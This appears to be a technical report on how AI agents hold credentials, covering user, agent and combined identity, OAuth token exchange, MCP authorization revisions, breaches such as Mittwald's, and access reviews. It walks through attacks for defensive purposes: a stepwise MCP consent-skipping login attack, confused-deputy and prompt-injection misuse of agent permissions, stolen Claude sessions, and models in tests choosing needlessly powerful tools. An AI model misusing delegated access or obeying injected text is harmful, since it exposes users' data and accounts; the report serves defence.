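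Neither company has explained exactly how the attacker got from the token to full control of the employee's account. An OAuth token normally lets a program read or change certain data, such as email and files, but not log in as the employee. Trend Micro suggests that the attacker may have found further credentials in the employee's email or files, or used the Google account to log in to other systems. Until someone publishes the missing step, it's hard to say how narrow the grant needed to be to stop the attack. A grant limited to the presentations the employee was working on would at least have given the attacker much less to start from.

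Closing the suite didn't fully protect its users, because shutting down a vendor's servers doesn't revoke tokens that someone has already copied. Vercel estimates that the compromise of Context.ai's Google application may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. It published the application's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could check whether their employees had connected it.

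### Stolen Claude sessions and the accounts behind them

An attacker may find an employee's computer easier to break into than the vendor's systems. On 1 September, Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned some users about stolen login sessions. A thief who copies a session, the data that keeps someone logged in, can use the account without the password or a second login code.

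Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces much of the notice, which one recipient posted online. Anthropic blamed ordinary password-stealing malware, including Lumma, and said it had no reason to believe the malware was related to Claude. Most of the programs it named run on Windows, and one affected a small number of Macs. The recipient admitted downloading a pirated game that contained the malware.

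The thieves wanted computing time. They used up the victims' allowances and, according to Malwarebytes, could also have triggered new purchases if a user had turned on automatic top-ups. Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded charges that it identified as unauthorised. It also warned that this didn't remove the malware, which could steal the next session in the same way, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*. The market for such logins evidently persisted, since Arghire (2026) reported in November, in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, that hackers were harvesting AI access tokens to run models at other people's expense.

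The published part of Anthropic's notice doesn't mention connected accounts. But a thief with a working Claude session could in principle ask Claude to search the owner's Gmail or Slack, if the owner had connected them. Claude would use the access the owner had already granted, so the thief wouldn't have to log in to either service.

#### Can an administrator revoke the grant?

This is hardest when an employee has connected a work account to a personal Claude account. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* confirms that an employee can do this with a work Gmail address unless the company turns on a setting that prevents it. The company's Claude administrator has no control over the personal account, so they can't sign the thief out of it or remove its connections. Turning on the setting afterwards blocks only new connections. The setting also covers only 21 services,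 which don't include GitHub or Datadog.

A company can revoke the access that employees grant to applications, at least for Google accounts. Push Security shows that a Google Workspace administrator can open an employee's profile and see which applications have access. Google also lets administrators block an application for the whole organisation.

Bold Security found that Claude appears in Slack as the same client whichever Claude account someone uses, so an administrator can't tell from Slack whether a grant belongs to the company's Claude account or to a personal one. Blocking Claude altogether also cuts off the employees who use it properly. If the administrator cancels only one employee's token, that employee can approve the connection again. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* mentions the same limit for its own revocation tool. For a known theft, cancelling the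 token is still the right first step, since the employee can reconnect later from the correct account. But the administrator first has to learn about the theft, and Anthropic sent its warning to the affected user.

If the malware were on the shop engineer's laptop, signing out of Claude would solve only part of the problem. According to Anthropic's notice, such malware also copies browser cookies and other programs' credentials. Those could include the GitHub token for 140 repositories and the Datadog key without scopes, and the engineer would have to cancel each separately. They would also have to remember the chat assistant from April. Its tokens are on the vendor's servers, where the malware can't read them directly, but a thief with a copied login session could use them through the assistant.

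## Whose identity the agent should use

The coding agent in the last section could change 140 repositories because it used the engineer's token. The shop could instead give the agent its own account, as AWS and Azure do with their diagnostic agents. But then the agent might show employees data they have no right to see. A system can prevent both problems by checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

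### Three designs and the permissions that result

In the formulas below, U is everything the user may do, A is everything the agent's own account may do, and S is everything the token's scopes allow. The symbol ∩ means only what the sets have in common.

| Design | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| User identity | U ∩ S |
| Agent identity | A |
| Combined identity | U ∩ A ∩ S |

Under user identity, a scope may remove very little of the user's access, as with a classic GitHub token that has the `repo` scope. Under agent identity, the company chooses the account's permissions and scopes together, so the scopes aren't a separate limit. In Azure's on-behalf-of flow, an administrator's permissions replace the agent's and can exceed them, so it isn't a combined design.

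Some products mix the designs. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running agents, each hosted agent automatically gets its own identity. But Microsoft says that either the caller's identity or the agent's may need a role on the databases and file stores that the agent's tools use. An administrator therefore has to find out which identity each tool uses.

### Two people ask the same agent

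Suppose the shop runs one diagnostic agent that any employee can question in the company chat. The agent's account can read every service's logs, because a fault can start anywhere, but it can't change anything. The agent's users include a senior engineer, who can read and change checkout in production, and a new employee on the warehouse team. Neither may read the payroll service's logs, which contain salaries. The scopes in this example are broad, so they don't restrict access any further.

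| Design | The senior engineer asks why checkout is failing | The new employee asks why payroll failed |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The agent reads checkout's logs and could also change its settings | The agent can't read payroll's logs |
| Agent identity | The agent reads checkout's logs and could also read payroll's | The agent reads payroll's logs and answers |
| Combined identity | The agent reads checkout's logs | The agent can't read payroll's logs |

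If the agent uses the identity of the person asking, a senior engineer's agent could change production while it looks for the cause of a problem. Read-only scopes would prevent this. If the agent has its own read-only identity, it can't change anything, whoever asks. But it can read payroll's logs while investigating a checkout problem, which is usually more access than the task needs.

#### The confused deputy

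The new employee asks why last night's payroll run failed. If the agent uses its own identity, it searches payroll's logs and quotes the line that explains the failure, and that line includes a colleague's salary. Datadog checked the request against the permissions of the agent's account, which may read those logs, and nothing in the request identified the new employee.

This is the confused deputy problem, which AWS's trust conditions guard against between customers. The deputy is a program that holds permissions and works for other people. It is confused when it uses those permissions for someone who doesn't have them. Surapani and colleagues explain that agents are prone to this because the person who asks, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the call can all be separate. They regard prompt injection as a variant, in which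 an outsider's text causes the agent to misuse the permissions of the person it works for.

The new employee isn't an attacker and may not know that payroll's logs are confidential. The shop could instruct the agent not to discuss payroll, but a model can fail to follow an instruction, and any list of confidential services would soon be out of date. User identity and combined identity are more reliable because Datadog checks the new employee's own permissions.

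Even then, the agent can leak data through its answers. If a payroll manager asks the same question in a shared channel, the agent may read the logs and post the salary where the new employee can see it. It could also repeat something it learned from the manager earlier. The shop should keep each user's investigation separate and have the agent send sensitive findings privately.

Because Datadog hides restricted log lines without an error, the agent should also tell the new employee that it searched only the logs they are allowed to read.

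#### The same problem during login

An MCP server can itself become a confused deputy. The Model Context Protocol security guide describes an attack on servers that connect many AI applications to another company's system:

1. The MCP server uses one fixed client ID, the name by which the other system recognises it, for all its users.
2. An engineer approves the connection once. The other system stores a cookie in the engineer's browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
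3. An attacker registers an application with the MCP server and sends the engineer a link that starts a login for it.
4. The engineer clicks. The other system recognises the client ID and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
5. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the other system as the engineer.

The other system treats the engineer's approval of the MCP server as approval of every application behind it. The guide therefore requires such a server to show its own consent page for each new application, listing the application's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the authorization code.

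### How the designs differ in daily use

| | User identity | Agent identity | Combined identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permission | Whatever the user has beyond the task, unless scopes remove it | Whatever the agent's account has beyond the task | Only what the user, the agent and the scopes all allow beyond the task |
| Attribution in logs | The user, often with no sign that an agent made the call | The agent, but not the person who asked | Both, if the token names both |
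| Unattended work at night | Needs a stored token from someone who is asleep | Works normally | Needs a fallback, because there is no user |
| When the employee leaves | The agent loses its access, perhaps in the middle of a scheduled task | Nothing changes | The agent stops working for that person but not for others |

If the agent uses the senior engineer's identity and a table is deleted, the logs may not show whether the engineer or the agent did it. Datadog helps by recording the application as well as the user, but many systems don't. If the agent has its own identity, the shop has to match the system's log with the agent's chat history to find out who asked for the deletion.

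Night-time work is the clearest argument against relying on user identity alone. When an alert fires at three in the morning, the agent starts investigating before anyone wakes up. It could use a refresh token from the on-call engineer, but it would then have that engineer's access every night, even when nothing is wrong. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an application acting for a user should request a missing scope, while one acting on its own behalf may give up, since nobody may be there to approve the request.

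Closing a former employee's account doesn't always end the agent's access, because some tokens work until someone revokes them separately. The Model Context Protocol guide to company-managed connections lists this among the drawbacks of letting employees authorise each server themselves. When someone leaves, an administrator has to revoke access in every service.

#### The case for user identity

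A company has usually spent years deciding who may see what. If the agent uses the identity of the person it is working for, those decisions apply to it immediately, and nobody has to write a second set of rules. For example, if only six people may read the payroll logs, the agent can read them only when it is working for one of those six. Any new restriction on a person also applies to their agent.

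The drawback is that the agent also inherits past mistakes in granting access, such as the engineer's leftover access to the finance team's code. Using the person's identity therefore works best where people's own permissions are already narrow and the token has read-only scopes.

#### The case for agent identity

One shared agent with its own account needs six grants, compared with up to 2,400 when the shop's engineers connect tools themselves. An administrator can review them in an afternoon, remove every write permission, and add access to a new database in one place. The agent also diagnoses a fault equally well no matter who is on call.

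But a shared agent needs more access with each team it serves. If it investigates checkout, payroll and the warehouse, it must be able to read data from all three, which increases what it could reveal to the wrong person. The shop could limit this by running a separate agent for each team. If everyone on a team is already allowed to read everything the team's agent can, the confused deputy problem largely disappears and the agent's own identity is enough.

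Combined identity seems best for an agent that anyone in the company can question. The agent's own account limits it to read-only access, and the user's permissions narrow that access further for each question. At night, the agent can use its own account alone, with fewer permissions, provided it sends its findings only to people who are allowed to read the logs it used.

### How one token can name two parties

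Combined identity requires the receiving system to know about both the user and the agent. OAuth has had a way to express this since 2020, when Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, defined token exchange. A program presents one or more tokens to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and receives a new one for a particular purpose:

1. The agent sends the engineer's token as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`.
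2. The authorization server checks both. A statement called `may_act` can record who is allowed to act for whom.
3. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the monitoring system.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "engineer@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "diagnostic-agent" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.monitoring.example",
  "scope": "logs_read",
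  "exp": 1796480100
}
```

Here `sub` names the engineer and `act` names the agent acting for them. `aud` (audience) names the one server that should accept the token. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970.

If the server leaves the `act` claim out of the token, the agent impersonates the engineer. A worked example from Token Protocol Explorer shows that a system can't distinguish this token from one the engineer obtained directly, so its logs record the agent's actions as the engineer's.

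Naming the agent in the token doesn't limit the agent's access. If the monitoring system reads only `sub` and `scope`, the agent still gets U ∩ S. The system could also look up the agent's permissions, but most systems have no record of another company's agents. Alternatively, the authorization server can remove any scope outside the agent's own grant before it issues the token. Then even a system that has records only of users enforces the combined limit, but only as precisely as the available scopes allow. For example, if the agent may read only checkout's logs but the vendor offers one scope for all logs, the agent gets all the logs that the user may read.

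The standards for agents are also unfinished. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that the user should approve a specific named agent, which would then have to prove its identity to get a token recording the chain from user to agent. That draft expired in February 2026. In April 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent format for `act`, because existing standards leave too much unspecified. It also points out that `act` is only text, and doesn't prove that the program presenting the token is the agent named there. A company should therefore ask each vendor what its tokens contain, and look at a real log entry before relying on the logs for attribution.

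### What each MCP revision fixed

MCP began with no authorization rules. Dhamsania (2026) traces the changes since then in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. The table combines that history with the changelogs the Model Context Protocol (2025) project publishes for each revision.

| Revision | Main change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Every developer had to invent their own login |
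| June 2025 | Clients must name the server they want a token for; MCP servers count as systems that check tokens | A malicious server could obtain a token meant for another service |
| November 2025 | Clients can request more scopes when a call needs them; applications can identify themselves by a web address that describes them | Clients had no standard way to add scopes gradually, and authorization servers knew little about unfamiliar applications |
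| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server answered, and never reuse its credentials with another | A client with many connections could send a login code or credential to the wrong place |

The June 2025 revision also moved the work of issuing tokens out of the MCP server. Parecki (2025), who works on identity standards at the login company Okta, explained that a dedicated authorization server now handles logins. A company can therefore use its existing login system, and MCP server developers don't have to build one.

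In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project also deprecated dynamic client registration, which let an unknown application register itself automatically. The consent-page attack described earlier depends on that feature. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that none of the July changes is new and that companies with established OAuth systems will recognise them all. This is reassuring about the design, but it also means MCP servers ran for well over a year without some ordinary precautions.

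Several of the rules depend on other software. The specification ties a token to a single server only if the authorization server supports this restriction. Clients must check the name of the authorization server if the response includes one, but the authorization server doesn't yet have to include it.

The official software kits have had faults too. In October 2026, the project disclosed that servers built with its TypeScript kit could accept tokens for a different service, which the rules had forbidden since June 2025. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), the developer must change a setting as well as install the update. A month earlier, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported that a malicious server could redirect the login of a client built with the Python kit. A company that runs its own MCP server can test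 for the TypeScript fault by sending the server a valid token for another service, which it should refuse.

The four revisions mostly restrict where a token can be used. None of them requires the token to identify the agent as well as the user, so an agent that connects through MCP with a normal login still acts under the user's identity.

### Connecting through the company's login system

Most companies use an identity provider, a central login system for all their applications. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets the identity provider decide which MCP servers each employee's AI application may use. The Model Context Protocol project has declared the extension stable. If the shop used it for Datadog, the connection would work like this:

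1. The engineer logs in to the AI application through the identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for access to Datadog.
3. The identity provider checks the engineer's groups and role against the shop's policy. If they match, it issues a signed statement called an ID-JAG.
4. The application exchanges the statement for an access token at Datadog's authorization server.

The engineer sees no consent page and can't connect a personal account by mistake. Atlassian, which supports the extension in its own products, explains that the ID-JAG is valid for only one authorization server, which still issues the access token. Datadog therefore still controls what the token allows.

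This solves much of the problem with employees who move or leave. The shop can change one group membership instead of finding tokens in six systems, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes how to manage an employee's access from their first day to their last. But the extension doesn't remove outdated permissions inside each system. If the engineer still has access to the finance team's logs in Datadog, the new token can include that access.

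It also controls only whether someone may connect. Ehsan Hosseini argues that a company still needs separate rules for sensitive actions (cited in InfoQ, 2026). A policy that lets the engineer use Datadog's MCP server doesn't prevent the agent from muting an alert there.

Support is also incomplete. Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch. WorkOS, which sells login software, lists ten services that Claude can reach this way, including Datadog, Notion and Slack. GitHub and AWS are not on the list, so the shop would need another method for those two of the three systems in the checkout investigation.

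### Gateways that hold the credentials

A gateway can cover systems that don't support the extension. The agent authenticates itself and its user to the gateway, which attaches a suitable credential to each call. The agent never receives the GitHub token, so malware on the engineer's laptop can't copy it. Because the gateway has both identities, it is also a practical place to calculate U ∩ A ∩ S. It could refuse the new employee's payroll question even if Datadog could identify only the agent's account.

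Dhamsania recommends a gateway for any company with more than a handful of MCP servers, because without one, each server's checks are only as strict as its developer makes them. A gateway can also record each tool's description and warn if it changes. For a single internal tool, Dhamsania considers checks in the server itself sufficient.

The gateway should get a separate token for each system, for example through token exchange, rather than pass on the token it receives. MCP forbids passing tokens on because the system behind the gateway may then record the wrong source for the call, and an attacker with a stolen token could use the gateway to extract data. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how an agent can exchange its identity token through the identity provider when the MCP server belongs to another company.

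A program that handles many people's credentials must also keep them separate, and several have failed to. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16498* (2026) describes a fault in an MCP server for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems. In one mode, the server could carry out a user's calls with a previous user's token. The fault received the maximum severity score of 10. At the shop, it could have let the new employee's question run with the senior engineer's permissions, a confused deputy created by a programming error. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, lists a similar fault in Asana's MCP server from June 2025 that could show one organisation's projects and tasks to another.

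### The Mittwald breach

A program that holds many working tokens is also an obvious target. The security company Wiz set up decoy systems to see who would attack them, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the attacks included credential theft. LiteLLM is a gateway between a company's applications and AI models.

The breach of Mittwald, a German web host, shows what such a theft can do. Its customers are mostly web agencies, and its MCP server let them connect AI assistants to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reconstructs the events from the company's own report:

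- On 21 October, the attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server. Over the next few days, they opened test accounts and behaved much like an ordinary customer.
- On 27 October, they registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. They read the session tokens of customers who had used the server.
- On 4 November, Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, identified the MCP server as the way in and switched it off.
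- By 6 November, it had examined 56 compromised customer projects and found no others.

The attacker didn't need passwords. Each token gave access to mStudio with the customer's full rights, including every project the customer could open. Two-factor login didn't help, because the customer had already completed it when Mittwald issued the token.

Mittwald's director, Robert Meyer, believes the attacker used AI because only seconds passed between some steps. But Martin (2026) points out in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that ordinary scripts are also that fast. It isn't known whether the flaw was in Mittwald's code or in an open-source MCP library. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that attackers struck again on the night before 12 November, this time through the company's website. Mittwald reported no access to its internal systems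 in that attack. On 13 November, the MCP server was still offline, and Mittwald was directing customers to its command-line tool instead.

#### Would short-lived or restricted tokens have helped?

A common response to this kind of theft is to make tokens expire quickly. If each token had lasted an hour, one that the attacker copied on 27 October would have been useless the same day. This would have protected customers who used the server only once. It would have done less for regular users, because an attacker who could still read the server's tokens would have got a new one each time they used it. Expiry also doesn't undo what the attacker has already done with a token. KIberblick advises affected customers to look for SSH users they didn't create, since such an account could let the attacker back into a project.

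Short token lifetimes also achieve little if the gateway stores refresh tokens, because a thief who can use those can keep obtaining new access tokens. Dhamsania warns against loading credentials when a server starts, since a company can't meaningfully revoke a token that stays in the program's memory. A gateway should fetch each credential when a call needs it.

Another reply is to make each token valid for only one server. A thief with the shop's Datadog token then couldn't use it at GitHub. At Mittwald, a token that worked only at the MCP server would have limited the thief to that server's tools instead of giving them access to the whole control panel. But the server needs a credential for the control panel, and an attacker inside the server may be able to get that too. A gateway has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it can obtain tokens for all six of the shop's systems.

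This restriction also doesn't help if an attacker misleads the agent, because the agent holds a valid connection to every server. A compromised server can return text that leads the agent to misuse the other servers, each of which still receives a correct token. Dhamsania cites a Palo Alto Networks test in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when an agent had five MCP servers connected.

Tokens kept outside a gateway are at risk too. Without a gateway, the shop's tokens would be on 200 laptops and on AI vendors' servers. The attacker behind the Vercel breach probably found their tokens on such a server. A breached gateway could expose everyone's access, while a stolen laptop exposes one person's. But the shop can watch one gateway much more closely and cancel all its tokens at once, as Mittwald did within days. Cancelling tokens on 200 laptops would take far longer, and the shop might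 not know about all of them.

Narrow permissions protect the shop in all of these cases. KIberblick recommends checking whether a token can be limited to single projects or to read access. At Mittwald, such a limit would have mattered more than the token's lifetime. If the shop's gateway can obtain only read-only tokens for diagnosis, an attacker who breaks into it can still steal logs and code, but can't add an account or change a server. The shop can handle repairs separately and require approval for each one, so the gateway never has standing write access.

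## What access reviews miss when agents hold credentials

An account's permissions may stop fitting their purpose as employees change teams, projects end and vendors add features. Companies look for such changes in access reviews, periodic checks in which someone confirms or removes each account's permissions. They designed these reviews for employees, who usually have one account in each system and a manager who knows what their job requires.

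### How a review works

Suppose the online shop reviews access every April and October. Each review has four steps:

1. An administrator exports a list of accounts from each system, with their roles and permissions.
2. The administrator sends each part of the list to someone who can judge it. This is usually the employee's manager or the person responsible for the system.
3. The reviewer confirms each permission or marks it for removal, and an administrator makes the removals.
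4. The shop keeps the list, the decisions, the reviewers' names and the dates, because an auditor will ask for them.

In October 2026, the engineer who moved to the warehouse team a month earlier appears on their new manager's list. The manager sees a GitHub account that can change well over a hundred repositories and doesn't recognise most of their names. The engineer will complain the same day if the manager removes access they need, but probably nothing will happen if the manager confirms access they don't need, so the manager confirms the whole list.

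### What four standards require

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies that many companies also use. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, applies to the shop because it takes card payments. Microsoft reproduces the PCI DSS access rules in a guide for customers. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's assessment of a service company's controls, so it matters most to vendors such as the shop's monitoring company.

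| Standard | Employees' accounts | Non-human accounts | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Review accounts (AC-2); check that each privilege is still needed and remove those that aren't (AC-6(7)) | AC-2 also covers system, shared and service accounts | The company decides |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Review access rights under the company's own access policy (Annex A, 5.18) | No separate review rule | The company decides |
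| PCI DSS | Check that access fits the person's job function, correct what doesn't, and have management acknowledge the result (7.2.4) | Check that access fits the function the account performs, with the same follow-up (7.2.5.1) | At least every six months for people; for other accounts, at an interval set by a risk analysis |
| SOC 2 | Guidance recommends periodic reviews of credentials | Guidance includes system and service accounts | The company decides |

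The SOC 2 entries are guidance because, as Drata explains, the "points of focus" that mention these reviews aren't part of the criteria. A 2022 revision gave more weight to reviewing credentials and, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022), encouraged companies to consider system and service accounts. A company could in principle satisfy an auditor without these reviews, but most will probably find it easier to do them, since the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice includes regular credential reviews among the questions companies should ask themselves before an audit.

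The PCI DSS rule requiring access reviews every six months became mandatory after 31 March 2025. According to myctrl.tools, it also covers accounts that employees use to reach third-party cloud services.

None of these rules mentions AI agents. A personal token isn't an account, so PCI DSS covers it through the six-monthly review of the engineer's account. An agent with its own identity has a system account, which the shop could review less often if its risk analysis allows. The shop should choose a short interval for any agent that can reach payment systems. PCI DSS also restricts when people can log in with a system account, so an engineer can't log in as the agent just to use its access. WithPCI lists the conditions, which include management approval, a time limit and a record that links every action to a person.

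Besides periodic reviews, NIST's AC-2 control requires a company to notify account managers when someone transfers, within a period the company sets. The shop should have checked the engineer's access when they moved in September.

### Five gaps between the list and the truth

The shop could follow all of these rules and still miss much of what its agents can do. The table shows five examples from the October review.

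| Gap | What the reviewer sees | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed identity | The engineer's GitHub account was active yesterday | A coding agent made most of yesterday's requests with the engineer's token |
| Separate consoles | The engineer has accounts in GitHub, Datadog and AWS | A chat assistant that the engineer stopped using in April is still connected to GitHub, Datadog and Slack |
| Divided ownership | Datadog's owner sees an agent that reads logs; Slack's owner sees one that posts messages | One agent can read customers' data and post it in a channel shared with another company |
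| Changing policy | The AWS agent's role has the same policy that the shop approved in April | AWS has since added log entries and cost reports to the policy |
| Incomplete removal | An administrator has removed the engineer's checkout role | An older token still works, and the assistant's vendor still has copies of checkout's logs |

#### Borrowed identity

The access review lists only the engineer, so the reviewer can't judge the agent's access separately. PCI DSS makes this worse because it requires reviewers to check whether access fits the person's job function. Changing code is part of an engineer's job, so write access passes the review, even though an agent that only diagnoses faults doesn't need it.

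*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, an access-management company, paid for the survey and helped to write it. In 31% of organisations, some agents operated under a human user's identity. Only 32% of respondents could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, although 64% agreed that their policies treated the two differently.

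#### Separate consoles

A list of accounts and roles may not include personal tokens or the applications employees have connected. An administrator may have to look for those elsewhere in the same system or in the company's Google settings. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, whose company Orchid sells identity software, writes that companies approve the agent and the software used to build it, but the accounts and tokens they use remain outside the usual review.

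The security company Semperis found that 43% of organisations that track AI identities authenticate and authorise them in a different system from the one they use for people. That can work well, provided the reviewer sees the AI and human identities together.

#### Divided ownership

The employee responsible for a company's Datadog account is right to let a diagnostic agent read logs, and the one responsible for Slack is right to let it report its findings there. But together the two permissions meet Simon Willison's three conditions for easy data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Neither employee approved that combination, because each could see only the permission for their own system.

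The shop would need to review each agent's permissions across all its systems and give one person the authority to restrict the combination. That person might leave both permissions in place but limit the agent to posting in internal channels.

#### Changing policy

AWS published nine versions of the agent's default policy in fourteen weeks under the same name, so a reviewer who compares policy names in April and October will find no difference. Approval records should include the version number so that the next reviewer can compare the contents.

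NIST has an additional control for privileged users, under which companies monitor changes to roles between reviews. The shop could apply the same idea to its agents by alerting their owner whenever a vendor-managed policy changes. This would have produced many alerts for the AWS agent in June, but a replacement policy written by the shop would produce none.

#### Incomplete removal

Removing a role doesn't always take effect immediately. NIST contrasts systems that withdraw privileges at once with those that do so only when the user starts a new session. An agent that runs for days may keep its old access for that long, and a separate API key may not depend on the role. The administrator can try the old token after the removal, which is better evidence that access has ended than a closed ticket.

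If the chat assistant saved the log lines it summarised in April, cancelling its token in October doesn't delete them. The shop has to ask the vendor to do that, and nothing on an access list would remind the reviewer to ask.

### How many companies keep an inventory

A company can review only the credentials it knows about. Estimates of how many companies keep a proper inventory of credentials vary widely, partly because the survey questions differed. Companies that sell identity or security software paid for most of the surveys, and respondents described their own employers, so small differences between the figures mean little.

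The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, in a study that Strata Identity paid for. Only 21% of organisations maintained a real-time inventory of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in every environment. In a Semperis survey, however, 65% reported that a formal system fully registers, authenticates and authorises their AI identities. That survey covered 1,100 professionals in eight countries, according to SecureWorld. A list updated quarterly might count as a formal system but not as a real-time inventory, which could explain much of the difference.

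The most direct figure on access reviews comes from Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026), which surveyed 235 security and IT leaders at large US and UK companies. Saviynt, which sells access review software, reports that 44% are implementing automated systems that grant, recheck and revoke AI access on a schedule, though many may not have finished. A headline figure in the report, that 86% of companies lack or don't enforce access policies for AI identities, is misleading because it includes 36% with partial policies and 8% who didn't know. Only 42% said they had no policy yet.

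In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security executives, 47% were confident they could identify all their agents, and 81% were concerned that nobody was properly reviewing excessive AI access.

#### Confidence and practice

Three other surveys compared what people believed with what they did or found. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran one in January for Token Security. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes another, which Cequence Security published with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. The third is Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026).

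| Sponsor | Sample | Belief | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents | 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than needed | 33% gave agents only least-privilege access |
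| Okta | 292 executives and 492 office workers | 90% of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools | 52% of workers had used an AI tool without approval |

The Cequence survey has the clearest mismatch, because the same people answered both questions about the same agents. The survey's other organisations relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. The Token Security figures are easier to reconcile, since a company that searches carefully is more likely to find an unknown agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement says 82% have unknown agents, but the respondents had already found those agents. The workers counted in Okta's figure may have used chatbots with no access to company systems, so the figure doesn't measure unknown credentials.

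Responsibility for agents' access is often unclear too. In Baron's survey, security teams were mainly responsible for it in 28% of organisations, engineering in 21% and IT in 19%. Identity and access teams were mainly responsible in only 9%, and another 9% of organisations had no clear owner. A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed.

Old agents may be the largest group that nobody reviews. Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring an agent. In the Cequence survey, companies had abandoned or indefinitely paused 31% of their agent pilots. Lagonsin notes that credentials from those pilots may still be active, though the survey didn't count them.

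### What usage data can and can't show

Software can help the reviewer by comparing an account's permissions with the audit logs. It flags any permission the account hasn't used for a certain period and suggests removing it. Lumos' *AI Automation Risk Report 2026* (2026), for example, counts access as dormant after more than 90 days without use. A similar NIST control calls for a company to disable whole accounts after a period of inactivity that it chooses.

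If the report showed that the engineer's account hadn't been used to open the finance team's repositories since 2022, the warehouse manager could remove that access with little risk.

It works less well for permissions that an agent needs only during unusual faults. Suppose the shop gave its diagnostic agent `dbm_read`, the Datadog permission that would have revealed the lock on the orders table. If faults that require it happen twice a year on average, at random times, the chance that none occurs in a given 90-day period is

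e^(−2 × 90/365) ≈ 0.61

The software would therefore recommend removing a useful permission in about 61% of reviews. A one-year period lowers that to about 14%, but abandoned access would then go unnoticed for a year. The shop could use 90 days for permissions that allow changes and a year for narrow read permissions with a recorded reason.

Usage also doesn't prove that a permission is needed. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, many models called a powerful tool when a standard one would have worked, and in a usage report each of those calls would count as evidence for keeping the permission. An agent that runs every night can keep an account looking active long after its owner has stopped reading the results. If an engineer and an agent share a token, the report combines their activity, so it may justify more access than either needs.

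### Standing access or temporary elevation

When the software flags the `dbm_read` permission, the company can either keep it as standing access or remove it and grant it temporarily during an incident.

Temporary elevation limits how long a thief or a misled agent can use the permission. Microsoft recommends it for privileged roles in its PCI DSS guide. But someone has to be awake to approve the request, and Pinto's study showed that even a short delay can cause the agent to miss a database lock. The approval system could also fail in the same outage that the agent is trying to diagnose.

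NIST allows a company to create emergency accounts quickly in a crisis, and a separate control removes or disables them automatically after a set time. NIST treats rarely used accounts differently, such as a local login for when the network is down. These "accounts of last resort" remain available and aren't disabled automatically.

For the shop, standing access still seems right for `dbm_read`, because the evidence may not last. Temporary elevation is better for changing a function's settings or reading payroll's logs, where misuse would do more harm and a few minutes' delay usually matters less. The shop should test `dbm_read` occasionally to make sure it still works, and mark those tests in the record so later reviewers don't mistake them for real use.

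An ordinary permissions export won't show permissions that an agent can request through temporary elevation but doesn't currently have. The reviewer has to check separately what each agent may request and who may approve it.

### Two review records

A useful record needs more than a name and a role. Katmor recommends listing each agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority and its actual behaviour. The table lists most of these for two credentials in the shop's October review, along with an expiry date and a decision. The details are invented.

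| | Engineer's personal token, used by a coding agent | Checkout diagnostic agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer, on the warehouse team since September | The head of the checkout team |
| Purpose | None recorded; the engineer says it is for a coding agent | Finding the causes of checkout faults |
| Systems | GitHub | Datadog, GitHub and AWS |
| Permissions | `repo`, which allows reading and changing every repository the engineer can | The twelve from the checkout investigation, but with GitHub's Actions permission at write level since July; also `dbm_read` |
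| Data reached | Code from the finance, search and warehouse teams, including any keys in old commits | Checkout's code, logs and function settings; traces from all services; database activity |
| Last use | 11 October, under the engineer's name | Logs on 11 October; Actions write on 14 July; `dbm_read` on 6 May |
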